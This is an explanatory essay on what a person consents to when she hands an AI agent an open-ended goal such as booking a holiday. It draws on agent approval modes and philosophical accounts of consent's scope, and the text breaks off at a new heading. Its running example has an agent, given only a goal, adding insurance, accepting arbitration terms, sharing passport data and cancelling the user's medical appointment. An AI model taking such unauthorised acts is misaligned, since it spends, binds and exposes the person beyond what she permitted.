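# Delegated authority for AI agents: what a person consents to when she authorises an open-ended goal

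## Handing a goal to an AI agent

An AI agent is software, usually with a language model at its core, that plans and carries out actions towards a goal a person gives it. The person types a sentence or two naming the result she wants. The agent may then perform dozens of acts she never named, such as spending her money, accepting terms in her name and passing her details to companies she has not heard of. Researchers on delegated authority for AI agents ask which of those acts she agreed to, which bind her, and who is responsible for the rest. People have sent others to do business for them since long before computers, so philosophers and lawyers already have answers for human delegates. How far those answers apply to software is disputed.

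*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes AutoGPT, a program that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, as a prominent early AI agent. AutoGPT drew attention in 2023 because users could tell it to research a market or order takeaway food. It was unreliable, and it asked for the user's consent before certain actions, a requirement its developers meant to relax over time. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which can order groceries or book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

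An instruction such as "book me a week's holiday for under $3,000" is an open-ended goal, meaning that it states a result and leaves the choice of acts to whoever carries it out. The payments news outlet PYMNTS uses a similar example and points out that the consumer has approved a budget, but the AI agent still has many choices to make within it.

### Goal, plan and action

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an AI agent, developers add other software, which Kolt sorts into planning, memory and tool use. Planning means breaking the goal into smaller tasks, and one popular method has the model work "step by step". Memory is an external store for information the task needs, such as the traveller's preferences or the fares found so far. Tools are connections to other programs and websites that let the agent query a search engine, fill in a form or submit a user's credentials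 to make a payment.

Kolt writes that to arrange a holiday, an AI agent would have to research destinations, judge them against the person's tastes and budget, draw up an itinerary, book flights and rooms, arrange a visa and look after the household while she is away. Kolt judged that no AI agent could yet do all of this independently. Products have come close to doing the booking independently. TTG Italia, in *Booking Holdings*, reports that Vayo, a travel assistant from Booking.com's owner, can now book every part of a trip for members of a private test programme, though the traveller must approve each booking.

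When the traveller gives her instruction, the plan does not yet exist, and its later steps will depend on the results of earlier ones. Flights sell out, fares change, and some websites refuse automated customers. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights on customers' behalf. When a supplier's site does not support such bookings, Vayo looks for an alternative, checks the price and gives the traveller a payment page to complete herself. Nobody could have listed those steps in advance without knowing which suppliers Vayo would be unable to book with.

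Her instruction also leaves a great deal out. Kolt's example is a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI: tell an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platform the agent may use, what transactions it may enter, which customers it may target or how it may advertise. The holiday request similarly lacks a destination, dates and any indication of what the traveller would give up for a lower price. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising a stated objective will often push whatever the objective left out to an extreme value. For example, the objective might include price but omit the freedom to change one's mind about a trip, which is harder to measure. How badly this affects AI agents that run on language models is an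 empirical question, since their training gives them plenty of material on what travellers usually want.

To some extent, a person who hands a goal to an AI agent does not want to know each step it will take. Legal scholars whom Kolt draws on observe that a person who delegates can reduce her risk by controlling every step, but then loses most of what she gained by delegating. A traveller can predict that the agent will buy a flight, but not that it will buy the 5:40 a.m. departure with a change in Frankfurt. She uses the agent so that she does not have to compare forty such flights herself. Theories of consent differ on whether agreeing to a kind of act covers an instance the person did not foresee.

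### Three forms of delegation

How much the traveller sees before the agent acts depends on whether she approves each act, approves a plan, or sets only a goal.

When a person approves each act, the AI agent prepares a step and waits for her approval. *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*, published by The Paypers, describes such a purchase. An AI agent from the company Booked AI found a flight, and the payment went ahead only after the customer had confirmed that flight and its fare. A Mastercard system tied the approval to the transaction, so a payment with different details would have failed and any further purchase would have needed a fresh approval. There is little doubt that the customer agreed to buy that flight at that price. It is less clear that the customer agreed to the conditions of the fare, if those were behind a link, and the customer never saw the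 flights that the agent had discarded.

A person can approve several steps at once by approving a plan. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role their design gives the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan directly, while a consultant asks for changes and the agent regenerates it. An approver also sees a plan, but only for transparency, and the agent starts work without waiting for her comments. It returns to her when it needs a password, meets an obstacle it cannot clear or reaches a consequential action that needs her signature. The same plan could appear on the screen in all three cases, but a user's silence after seeing it is much weaker evidence of agreement than her click on an "approve" button.

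Even an approved plan is less specific than the actions that carry it out. "Fly to Lisbon, 3 to 10 May" leaves the fare type open. If the Lisbon flights sell out and the AI agent revises its plan, it is no longer following the plan the traveller approved.

A person who gives an AI agent only a goal takes the role that Feng and colleagues call observer. The agent makes every decision, and she has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this design may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because simple errors can compound over many steps. AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents, nevertheless allows something similar. Its "open" mandate records constraints such as a budget and lets the agent buy on its own within them, whereas its "closed" mandate authorises a specific amount for a finalised purchase.

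Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, offers all of these. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In Plan mode, it reads and explores, writes a proposal, and ordinarily makes no edits until the user accepts. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond her request or appear to result from hostile text the program has read. Auto mode also prompts the program to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

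The classifier estimates whether the person's request covers an act, which is the question in dispute when something goes wrong. It may estimate well, and it may catch acts that a tired user would approve without much thought; approval rates in practice are relevant to that. But even when it correctly predicts what she would accept, she has not approved the act herself.

Feng and colleagues stress that this level of independence is a design decision, separate from how capable the software is. A developer can build a highly capable AI agent that still stops before every action. Someone other than the person delegating therefore often chooses the form of delegation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode unless the user had set something different. An October update extended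 the default to most of the company's Claude apps on those plans. Users get a notice and can switch back. A user who dismisses the notice and keeps typing instructions as before has moved from approving actions to setting goals.

Other writers divide the range differently. Rida (2025) counts four degrees in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, a trainee lawyer's essay on European law. They go from filling a shopping cart that a human confirms to carrying out the whole sequence of comparing, booking and paying. The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes one scale that uses "consultant" for the AI's role and another that uses it for the user's.

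### Five acts and three questions

Suppose the traveller has set only the goal, and the AI agent has access to her browser, her payment card, her passport details and her calendar. It might do any of the following:

1. book a refundable flight within the budget;
2. accept a non-refundable fare because it is cheaper;
3. add travel insurance;
4. accept a booking site's terms, which include an arbitration clause (a promise to take disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court), and pass her passport data to a broker;
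5. cancel a medical appointment that clashes with the only affordable dates.

The $3,000 limit rules out none of these actions. PYMNTS mentions the non-refundable fare and the insurance as choices an AI agent can make without asking again. Accepting terms is also plausible. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that software acting for businesses can already buy services, commit funds and accept terms without human review. Cancelling the appointment is furthest from what the traveller had in mind, though it serves the goal as she stated it.

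Approving each act separately might not have caught all of this. A payment screen would probably have listed the flight, the fare and the insurance. The terms would have had a box to tick, and many travellers tick it without reading them when they book for themselves. The agent might never have asked about the appointment, because the approvals that travel companies describe cover bookings and payments, and cancelling an appointment may be neither.

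Each act raises three questions, which use the following terms. The principal is the person on whose behalf someone or something else acts, here the traveller. A third party is anyone else who deals with the agent or is affected by its acts, such as the airline, insurer, broker or clinic.

Whether the act was permitted is a question about consent. Consent is an act or attitude by which a person releases another from a duty owed to her, making permissible something that would otherwise be wrong. For example, passing on someone's passport data ordinarily wrongs her if she hasn't agreed to it, but may not wrong her if she has.

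Whether an AI agent's act binds the person who gave it a goal depends on authorisation. To authorise an agent is to give it the power to act in one's name, so that its acts count as one's own. If an agent accepts a non-refundable fare for a traveller and its acceptance counts as hers, the airline can keep her money when she falls ill.

Those who might be liable for the harm include the traveller, the company that supplied the AI agent and the business on the other side of the deal. Rida notes that the software itself cannot be liable under European law because it has no legal personality and nobody can sue it.

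The answers to these questions can differ for the same act. The traveller may never have wanted a non-refundable fare but still owe the airline for it. The clinic did nothing wrong in acting on what looked like an ordinary cancellation, but she has lost her appointment, and the slot may have gone to another patient. Sellers and lawyers also differ on when an agent's act binds the user. According to PYMNTS, retailers such as Target already treat an AI agent's choices as the customer's own. Rida reads European law more narrowly, as binding the user only when the agent acts within the authority she gave or when a seller could reasonably rely on the appearance of authority.

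### The word "agent"

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "agent", which has different meanings in different fields. In computing, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, a definition Feng and colleagues take from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Philosophers generally reserve "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally, and often connect it with moral responsibility. Economists use "agent" broadly for a party whose work another party, the principal, relies on.

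Lawyers use the word "agent" more strictly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law that Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship of trust between two persons. The principal shows that she wants the other to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. By that test, a company's directors are not its shareholders' agents, although economists treat them as a standard example. Lord Herschell, an English judge, complained in 1897 that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused".

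A program can be an agent in the computing sense even when it is unsettled whether it is one in philosophy or law. The safer terms are "AI agent" for the software and "legal agent" for a person who acts for another under the law of agency. Calling the program just "the agent" in a sentence about who is legally bound assumes that it is a legal agent.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

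Philosophical argument and legal doctrine concern what an instruction *should* be taken to cover. They can provide reasons why a holiday budget does or does not cover insurance, and court decisions and statutes show what a particular legal system has settled. None of these can establish what an AI agent will do when given the instruction.

Experiments and field studies can measure how people word their requests, how closely they read what they approve, and how AI agents interpret what they receive. If a survey found that nine in ten travellers would object to a non-refundable fare, it would not follow that a particular traveller had withheld her consent, or that the airline must refund her. Either conclusion also requires a principle about whose expectations count, which has to come from argument or law.

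There may be little evidence about a single disputed booking. PYMNTS reports that there is often no record of what the shopper allowed and what the AI agent decided on its own. The American Arbitration Association, which is introducing its own protocol to address this, observes that people who deal with one another leave behind messages, drafts and copies as a by-product. When software completes the checkout, the traveller's one-sentence instruction may be the only part of the exchange in her own words.

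## What an act of consent covers

When a traveller types "book me a week's holiday for under $3,000", the scope of her consent is the set of acts it makes permissible. Philosophers disagree about what determines that scope, and Dougherty (2021) compares three answers in *The Scope of Consent*. Bromwich (2023), in a review of the same title, gives the example of someone who borrows a car and may run errands in it but may not enter it in a demolition derby. For uses between these two, the borrower has to judge what the owner permitted without being able to read the owner's mind, and a wrong guess violates the owner's rights.

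Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* describes several accounts of what an act of consent covers, each combining a view of what consent is, a principle for its scope and an argument for both. On the mental account, the giver's intention fixes the scope. On the successful communication account, the receiver must also have understood that intention. Dougherty rejects both and defends an evidential account, on which the scope depends on how well the evidence supports an interpretation of the giver's intention.

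None of these philosophers is writing about software, and they might not accept the verdicts on the holiday booking, which are extrapolated from their principles. The extrapolation also needs an assumption about who receives the traveller's consent. The natural candidate is the company that runs the program, because it owes her duties from which her consent could release it, such as not charging her card without permission. The program itself probably owes her no such duty. However, nobody who works at the company will read what she typed.

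In the holiday example, accepting the cheaper, non-refundable fare and adding travel insurance are both good tests of the accounts. Whether either purchase binds her is a separate question.

### The mental account

On the mental account, a person consents by being in the right state of mind and need not do anything outward. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander describes consent as waiving one's right to object, or as accepting without objection that someone else crosses one's moral or legal boundary. Under the matching rule for scope, the Permissive Intention Principle, an act falls within a person's consent if and only if she intends to release the other party from the duty not to do it, provided she has no conflicting intention.

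This account rests on an argument from autonomy, which holds that consent matters because it lets people control their own moral boundaries, and that this control is greatest when a decision alone is enough to move them. "The Permissive Intention Principle", a chapter of Dougherty's book, extends the argument to scope, arguing that controlling whether one consents has little value unless one also controls what one consents to.

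The mental account implies that a private thought can change what somebody else is free to do, which may seem strange. *Permissive consent*, which ultimately rejects the account, gives its defenders' answer. They hold that whether an act wrongs someone depends only on her state of mind, while whether the person who did it deserves blame depends on what he could reasonably believe about her state of mind. A patient who wants an operation has to tell the surgeon, but on this view her decision itself makes the operation permissible.

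Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, defend this position against an earlier paper by Dougherty. They agree with Dougherty that a promise must be communicated to the other person, but deny that consent must be. In one of their cases, Jane wants Jim at her party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken instead tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, replies that Jane did express her decision publicly, by asking Ken. The case therefore does not count against the view that consent requires some behaviour, and Dougherty had required communication only where the stakes were high.

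Alexander and colleagues also argue that Dougherty's view distorts blame in the criminal law. They compare two cases. One man has sex with a woman who he knows is willing but has not communicated it, and another has sex with a woman who he knows is unwilling. If consent requires communication, both men knowingly acted without consent, so Dougherty seems bound to call them equally culpable. Dougherty answers that an act is either permissible or not, but wrongness comes in degrees. Stealing a pear and murdering someone are both impermissible, but they are not equally wrong. Sex without expressed consent is wrong, but it is much worse when it is also against the person's will, and the law can treat the two differently. The same reasoning would apply to purchases. Buying insurance that the traveller would have welcomed might still exceed what she permitted, but it would wrong her less than buying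 insurance she had refused.

An open-ended goal raises a different problem for the mental account. The traveller has communicated something, but she may not have thought about fare conditions or insurance at all.

On this account, her consent can cover some things she did not foresee. In *The Permissive Intention Principle*, Dougherty treats a permissive intention as dividing possible interactions into those the person intends to permit and the rest. If the traveller means to permit any economy flight within her budget, that includes the 5:40 a.m. departure, even though she never pictured it. The non-refundable fare is included if she meant to permit any fare, but not if she meant only fares she could cancel. If she never thought about refunds, she may have no intention that settles whether the fare is included. Because the principle requires an intention to permit, the fare then falls outside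 her consent. Insurance is more clearly outside it, since a person thinking about flights and hotels has usually formed no intention about a separate product.

A defender of the mental account could credit her with a general intention to permit whatever serves the goal. That would cover the fare and the insurance, but it would also cover cancelling her medical appointment. The defender could instead appeal to what she would have permitted if asked. But Alexander regards consent as something a person does, and a prediction about her answer is not something she has done. The appeal to autonomy is also weaker, because she has exercised no control over a choice she never considered. These objections do not refute the mental account for a patient agreeing to an operation she has discussed, but the account fits open-ended goals badly because people set such goals partly to avoid forming the detailed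 intentions it relies on.

### Mistakes about what one is permitting

On both the mental account and the successful communication account, X's consent to Y covers an action only if X intends to release Y from the duty not to do it. Dougherty calls this requirement the Intention Condition.

Dougherty's case against it relies on people who give permission under a false belief. In a variation by Woodard, the owner of a summer house tells a guest, "Please, bring your dog!" The owner believes the dog is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. The guest seems free to bring it, even if the owner privately intended to keep Labradors out. In Bromwich's version, an owner agrees to lend a car only because she wrongly believes it won't start. *Permissive consent* has a similar case, in which a woman hoping to please her boss invites the boss to ride a vintage motorcycle. She plans to act surprised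 when it fails to start, but it starts and the boss rides off. The boss does not seem to have wronged her. Dougherty concludes that when a person's public meaning conflicts with her private intention, the public meaning prevails.

Woodard agrees about the dog but thinks defenders of the Intention Condition could accept that there was no consent in such cases and say that the receiver is blameless for acting on what looked like consent. Woodard also finds many of the cases too contrived to have a clear intuition about whether consent is what went wrong. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, counted 52 of these cases in the book. In one, a drinker tells a stranger aloud to try on his hat while trying to forbid it by telepathy.

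A traveller could easily make this kind of mistake by believing that airlines refund every ticket when she types "take the cheapest fare you can find". Under the Intention Condition, a non-refundable fare would be outside her consent, but the public meaning of her instruction covers it. Dougherty's cases favour the public meaning. However, in each of those cases the person names the act, such as bringing the dog or taking the car. The original holiday instruction does not mention fares, so it has much less public meaning to weigh against her private assumptions. The mistake cases may defeat the Intention Condition without showing that an instruction that does not mention fares permits every kind of fare.

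### The successful communication account

On the successful communication account, a person consents if and only if she succeeds in communicating to the receiver that she is giving permission. This requires uptake, meaning that the receiver understands her. Her consent covers an act when the receiver correctly interprets her behaviour as intended to permit it. The argument for this account is that a person does not really control other people's behaviour unless they act *because* she has consented.

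Dougherty objects that consent can exist before the other person learns of it. If a car's owner leaves a friend a note offering the car, it seems odd to say that the owner has not consented until the friend reads it. Another chapter of the book, *Why We Should Reject the Uptake Condition*, argues that consent does not require uptake because a public commitment can be enough. Bromwich thinks this overlooks why requiring uptake is attractive. Suppose the note slips behind a shelf, or the owner's partner takes it to deliver and forgets. The friend then has no good reason to think she may take the car, and cannot justify taking it by appealing to a note she never saw.

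The giver's own understanding also matters. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018) proposes a minimal standard, under which she must know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. The traveller could easily meet the first two requirements, but nobody asked her about insurance or the conditions of a fare.

It is unclear what counts as uptake by an AI agent. If uptake requires a mind that recognises the traveller's intention, there may have been none, because no employee saw the instruction and people disagree about whether language models recognise intentions. She would then have consented to nothing, not even the refundable flight she plainly asked for. Under a looser standard, uptake occurs when the program correctly interprets her instruction and acts on that interpretation. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude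 Code's auto mode does something like this.

Even the looser standard excludes some purchases the traveller would have liked. Suppose a booking site adds insurance by default and the AI agent leaves the box ticked. She may have wanted insurance, but the agent did not interpret anything she wrote as permission to buy it, so the purchase is outside her consent. Whether her consent covers a non-refundable fare depends on what she intended. Suppose the agent infers from her budget that she would give up refunds for a lower price. If she did intend to permit that, her consent covers the fare. If she assumed she could cancel, the agent misread her and the fare is outside her consent. If she had no intention about refunds, the agent had nothing to interpret correctly. The successful communication account therefore has the same trouble with open-ended goals as the mental account.

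### The evidential account

In Dougherty's own view, consent is behaviour that deliberately expresses the giver's will about how the receiver acts. The giver can do this by expressing permission or by issuing a directive, such as a request or an invitation. Consent does not require uptake. In Ichikawa's example, someone removes a dog from its owner's house because the owner asked him to walk it. The request is an excellent justification if anyone challenges him.

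According to Bromwich, most scholars hold that people cannot consent without understanding that they are doing so. Dougherty departs from that view by allowing that a directive can give consent. This suits AI agents well, because a traveller who types an instruction is not thinking about releasing a company from its duties, but she is asking for something, and on Dougherty's account that can be enough. Ichikawa objects that a directive expresses a will about what somebody else does, whereas a permission may express only a will to give up a right of one's own. An open-ended goal adds a complication, since it mainly expresses a will about a result, and it is much less clear what the traveller has willed about the acts that lead to it.

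The argument for the evidential account is that consent matters morally because the receiver could cite it to justify an act to the giver. This is Dougherty's Interpersonal Justification Argument, and it leads to a rule for scope based on evidence that both parties ought to recognise. Under the rule, the Due Diligence Principle, an action A is within the scope of X's consent to Y at a time *t* if and only if three conditions hold:

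1. X consents at *t*, or consented earlier and has not since revoked the consent.
2. At *t*, the available reliable evidence gives sufficient support to the interpretation that X means the consent-giving behaviour to cover Y's doing A.
3. At *t*, the enhanced reliable evidence also gives that interpretation sufficient support.

Evidence is reliable if both the person giving consent and the person receiving it must reasonably accept that it is relevant to interpreting the consent. It can include conventions, the conversation and what the receiver knows about the giver, and no source automatically outweighs the others. Woodard counts evidence within the receiver's reach as available even if the receiver has not noticed it. Enhanced evidence is what the receiver would have after carrying out any duty to investigate, for example by asking. How much evidence an interpretation needs depends partly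 on the consequences of a misunderstanding.

In the holiday case, a purchase can meet one of the second and third conditions and fail the other. Suppose a non-refundable fare saves the traveller $60 on a $700 ticket, and her saved preferences include "lowest price". The available evidence may support buying it. But $700 is a lot to lose, and asking her would take one message. If she would have answered that her mother is ill and she might have to cancel, the enhanced evidence does not support the purchase, and it is outside her consent even though she was never asked. If instead she would have agreed to the fare but nothing on hand indicated this, the second condition fails, and she has not consented to the fare in that case either. How much support is needed could change if the fare saved $300, or if the ticket cost only $60.

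Insurance would often be outside the scope of the traveller's consent. Booking sites commonly sell it as an extra, and a request for a holiday does not ordinarily include a request to insure it. But if she has bought insurance for each of her last five trips, or her visa requires it, that is evidence that her consent covers it. The evidential account gives an answer here even if she did not think about insurance when she typed the instruction. This is its main advantage over rival accounts for open-ended goals.

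An AI agent can carry out due diligence by searching her records and asking her questions, but the duty to do so presumably rests with the company that designed it. Diligence requires just as much of a company that discourages its agent from asking clarifying questions, as Anthropic does in auto mode. On Woodard's reading of "available", the evidence also includes years of her correspondence if the agent has access to her mailbox. An old email complaining about a lost fare might then limit what she has permitted, even if the agent never opened it. Searching for that email could itself be an intrusion that needs her consent.

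### Disputes over diligence

Woodard finds an imbalance in Dougherty's evidential account. Consent requires a deliberate expression of will, so nobody can consent by accident, but the scope of that consent depends on evidence outside the giver's control. Dougherty admits that allowing accidental consent would make the account more unified and is tentatively willing to allow it, but finds it implausible that one person could justify sex by citing another's negligent behaviour. Woodard replies that the account's treatment of mistakes already has a similar result. Someone who misunderstands the wording of a sexual proposal and agrees to it may, given the public meaning of the words, have consented to an act he did not have in mind.

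The imbalance would affect the traveller too. She decides whether to start the AI agent, but booking conventions and her own past purchases help determine how much she has permitted. This is a problem if the point of consent is control. The other accounts avoid it, but they give her control only over acts she had some intention about.

The principle may not settle disputes in practice. Woodard points out that to apply it, people must work out what evidence each party should reasonably accept, with no definition of "reasonable", and then weigh the stakes and the burden of investigating. In the thought experiments, the author supplies most of these facts. Dougherty concedes, in a passage that Bromwich quotes, that the notion of what someone must reasonably accept does "a lot of heavy lifting" and that the principle explains less as a result. Bromwich still thinks these problems can be overcome.

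Woodard imagines a receiver objecting that the giver had a duty to disclose her highly specific preferences. A travel company could say this to a customer who never mentioned refunds, and she could answer that wanting to be able to cancel is not a highly specific preference. The Due Diligence Principle leaves that question to judgement.

Woodard also suspects that the principle merges the question of whether someone consented with the question of whether another person could permissibly act on what looked like consent. A receiver with misleading evidence might be justified in acting even though no consent existed. *Dissent-Sensitive Permissions* (2022) somewhat supports the other side by arguing that conventions can change what is permissible, rather than only make a person's mistaken belief reasonable. This helps less with AI agents, which are probably too new for settled conventions about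 what they may buy without asking.

Ichikawa makes a related objection using a medical case from Dougherty's book. A patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor cannot tell whether she means to agree to a biopsy. It is natural to say that the doctor should check whether she has consented. But under the Due Diligence Principle, the doctor should be confident that she has not, because the evidence is insufficient. Ichikawa finds it strange that, if the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks, her consent can come to cover the biopsy even though she has done nothing more.

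Ichikawa instead treats diligence as a secondary duty to make sure that one is respecting another person's consent. Suppose someone asks to use Ichikawa's back yard to meet some friends, and Ichikawa says yes just as a passing train drowns out the words. On this view Ichikawa has consented, so a visitor who goes ahead without checking is careless about Ichikawa's property rights but does not violate them. An earlier article by Dougherty, *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* (2018), is closer to this position. It describes a "Duty of Due Diligence" to investigate whether a sexual partner is willing, and is meant to be acceptable to people who hold the mental account.

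The Due Diligence Principle may also demand too much checking. Ichikawa considers a doctor with a foreign degree who works among xenophobic patients. Under the principle, unless the doctor finds specific evidence that a patient would accept a foreign-trained doctor, operating on that patient falls outside the patient's consent and counts as assault, even if the patient isn't prejudiced. An AI agent choosing among forty flights could face the same burden, because some travellers refuse to fly with particular airlines. Low stakes would reduce the checking required, but how much is again a matter of judgement.

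Choosing between Dougherty's principle and Ichikawa's alternative could change what the traveller can complain about. Suppose she was content for her instruction to cover a non-refundable fare, but the AI agent had little evidence of that when it bought one. Under the Due Diligence Principle, the company spent her money without her consent. If diligence is a separate duty, she may have consented, and the company's fault was letting its software buy the ticket without checking. She could still accuse the company of carelessness, but would have a weaker case for getting the $700 back.

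## Consenting to a task and consenting to its outcomes

The traveller asked for a week's holiday for under $3,000. The ticket that makes this possible may be one she cannot cancel, from a seller she has never heard of, for a flight that means getting up at three in the morning. She agreed to buy it as part of a cheap holiday, but it is less clear that she agreed to buy it under those other descriptions.

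### Consent under a description

Onora O'Neill argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that someone who consents to an act under one description does not automatically consent to it under another. Consent, like belief and hope, is a propositional attitude, a state of mind directed at a statement about the world. Such attitudes are opaque, so someone can believe that the plumber is at the door without believing that her neighbour's son is, even if the plumber is her neighbour's son. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* likewise defines consent as given to another person's act "under a certain description".

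In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill argues that consent to a proposal may not extend to its logical implications, its causal consequences or its more specific features. One example comes from Alder Hey, an English hospital, where some parents had consented to the removal of tissue but objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, yet O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic. If A entails B, a person who does not see the entailment can consent to A without consenting to B. The same applies to causal consequences, so a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not agreed to receive the bad news.

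Suppose the cheapest fare to Lisbon is non-refundable. A traveller who does not know this can agree to buy the cheapest fare without agreeing to buy a non-refundable one, even though they are the same purchase. O'Neill thinks it is too broad to treat typing the instruction and raising no objection as tacit consent, because that would count people as agreeing to everything they do not actively refuse. People stay silent because they have not noticed something or because objecting would have bad consequences for them, so a traveller who never opens the AI agent's activity log has not approved what is in it.

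If consent had to cover an act under every description, nobody could consent to anything. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the example of drawing blood, which can also be described as moving the tip of a steel cylinder north-north-east at 3 km/h. The paper argues that a patient must understand the act only so far as it changes what the doctor may do to him. Here, he must understand that the doctor will put a medical needle into his arm and take blood. He and the doctor need not think of the act in the same way.

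The article's hard case shows how difficult it is to find the right level of detail. Vincent agrees to let a doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin needle used for blood tests, but the doctor uses a much wider one that he would have refused. Vincent knows what a needle is and would admit that this is one, but he did not think he was permitting the doctor to use it.

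This approach suggests asking which of the traveller's rights an AI agent's act touches. Booking the 5:40 a.m. flight instead of the 9:00 uses a permission she plainly gave, to spend her money on a flight within the budget. Passing her passport data to a broker concerns her privacy, which the instruction did not mention. Fare conditions are closer to Vincent's needle, since buying either kind of ticket spends her money but she might have refused one of them. The account of scope also matters, since opacity is more damaging on the mental account than on the evidential one.

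### Ends, means, side effects and risks

A person who sets a goal might accept the end, the means, the side effects or the risk of something unforeseen. She can accept any of these without the others.

The end is the result she wants, and the means are the acts that bring it about. Wanting the end commits her to very little about the means. She can want a holiday, for example, without wanting to sell her car to pay for it. But if she knows that a goal has only one possible means, she can hardly claim to have authorised the goal and not the means. A holiday abroad requires a ticket, but the ticket doesn't have to be non-refundable, so authorising the holiday leaves that choice open.

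Side effects are results that do not help to bring about the end. For example, a hotel may put a $500 hold on the traveller's card, leaving her short when her rent is due. She gains nothing from the hold, although she might have accepted it if someone had told her about it. Whether something is a means or a side effect can depend on the AI agent's plan. Travel insurance is a means if the agent buys it to get a discount that the seller offers only with insurance, and a side effect if the agent buys it by overlooking a box that the seller had already ticked.

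Risk differs from all of these because the event may never happen. O'Neill observes that a patient may consent to an operation and yet not regard even its likely consequences as something she consented to. Suppose a traveller considering the $700 non-refundable fare, which saves her $60, thinks there is a 5% chance she will have to cancel. Her expected loss is 0.05 × $700, or $35, which is less than the saving, so the cheaper fare is a reasonable gamble. If she knowingly takes it and then falls ill, she cannot complain that the purchase went beyond her consent.

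She has still not agreed to lose $700. If the airline gives refunds to passengers with a doctor's certificate, the fact that she accepted the risk is no reason for the AI agent to miss the deadline for claiming one. It also doesn't permit the agent to cancel the trip to book a cheaper one, because the agent would then be causing the loss itself. By accepting a risk, she gives up her complaint about being exposed to it, but she can still complain about anyone who deliberately causes the harm or carelessly makes it worse.

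When she accepts that "something might go wrong", it is harder to say what she has accepted. She cannot estimate how likely it is or how much she could lose, and she may not even believe it. In another case from *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a doctor carefully explains the risks of an experimental vaccine to Miguel, a cancer patient. After his first injection, she asks whether he is worried about the risks, and he replies that he is sure the vaccine is safe because she is a doctor. By the article's minimal standard, his consent to the injection seems valid, but he can hardly have accepted a risk he does not believe exists. Likewise, a traveller who dismissed a warning that an AI agent can make mistakes may have permitted it to run without accepting its mistakes.

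### Informed consent to acts nobody has chosen yet

Miguel's trial shows that consent can be valid when important facts are unknown, since researchers run such trials to find out whether a drug is safe. However, Miguel knew what the doctor would do to him and didn't know only what effects it would have, whereas the traveller does not know what the AI agent will do.

Biobanks are a closer precedent. They store blood, tissue and health data for research that nobody has designed yet, so they cannot tell donors which studies will use their samples. Medical ethicists have argued about this for more than two decades. *Public Attitudes toward Biobanking of Human Biological Material for Research Purposes* distinguishes the main forms of consent. The table lists them with rough equivalents for the holiday.

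| Form of consent | What the donor agrees to | Holiday equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study with a defined purpose, risks and benefits | Approving one flight at one price |
| Blanket | Any future use, without restriction | "Do whatever it takes" |
| Broad | A range of unspecified future studies, with some restrictions | "Book any economy flight and a hotel near the beach, and nothing else" |
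| Tiered | The categories of research that the donor selects | Allowing flights and hotels but not insurance |
| Dynamic | Types of research that the donor accepts or refuses over time, through a digital interface | Answering questions by phone while the AI agent works |

The bare holiday instruction falls somewhere between blanket and broad, because its only limit is the budget.

Critics of broad consent object that donors who know nothing about particular studies cannot make an informed choice, so their consent is not fully autonomous and is therefore unethical. Sheehan (2011) takes up this objection in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* and, like other defenders of broad consent, answers that the donor makes an informed choice about who will decide and under what rules. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes broad consent as consent to governance. The donor considers the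 biobank's aims and the committee that oversees it, and decides whether to trust them.

*The ethics of biobanking* adds that all consent is consent to types of action. A patient who agrees to an ordinary study does not approve each movement of the researcher's hands, and nobody asks her to consent again when the hospital replaces a member of staff. Broad consent therefore differs from specific consent only in degree, as long as it covers a restricted set of acts by a restricted set of people. This is a good reply to anyone who uses O'Neill's argument to demand consent to every detail. O'Neill herself does not demand this, and she considers wholly specific consent an illusion.

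*Ethics and biobanks* argues that general information is enough for consent if it covers everything relevant to a person's choice, as it can when many studies have much the same risks and benefits. It does not count consent to biomedical research as consent to forensic work or immigration checks. By this standard, the traveller does not need a separate description of each of forty similar flights, but she does need to be told about a purchase with different stakes, such as a ticket she would lose if she fell ill.

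*Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* rejects the usual case for broad consent, including the claims that it respects autonomy and carries little risk. It also argues that the usual safeguards either rule out all research or miss the important problems. In *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach*, informants from Malaysian biobanks all called their model broad, but most of what they described was closer to blanket consent, which sets no limits. If people who run a biobank can confuse the two, a traveller who has set only a budget may well believe that she has set limits on her consent.

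### Asking again

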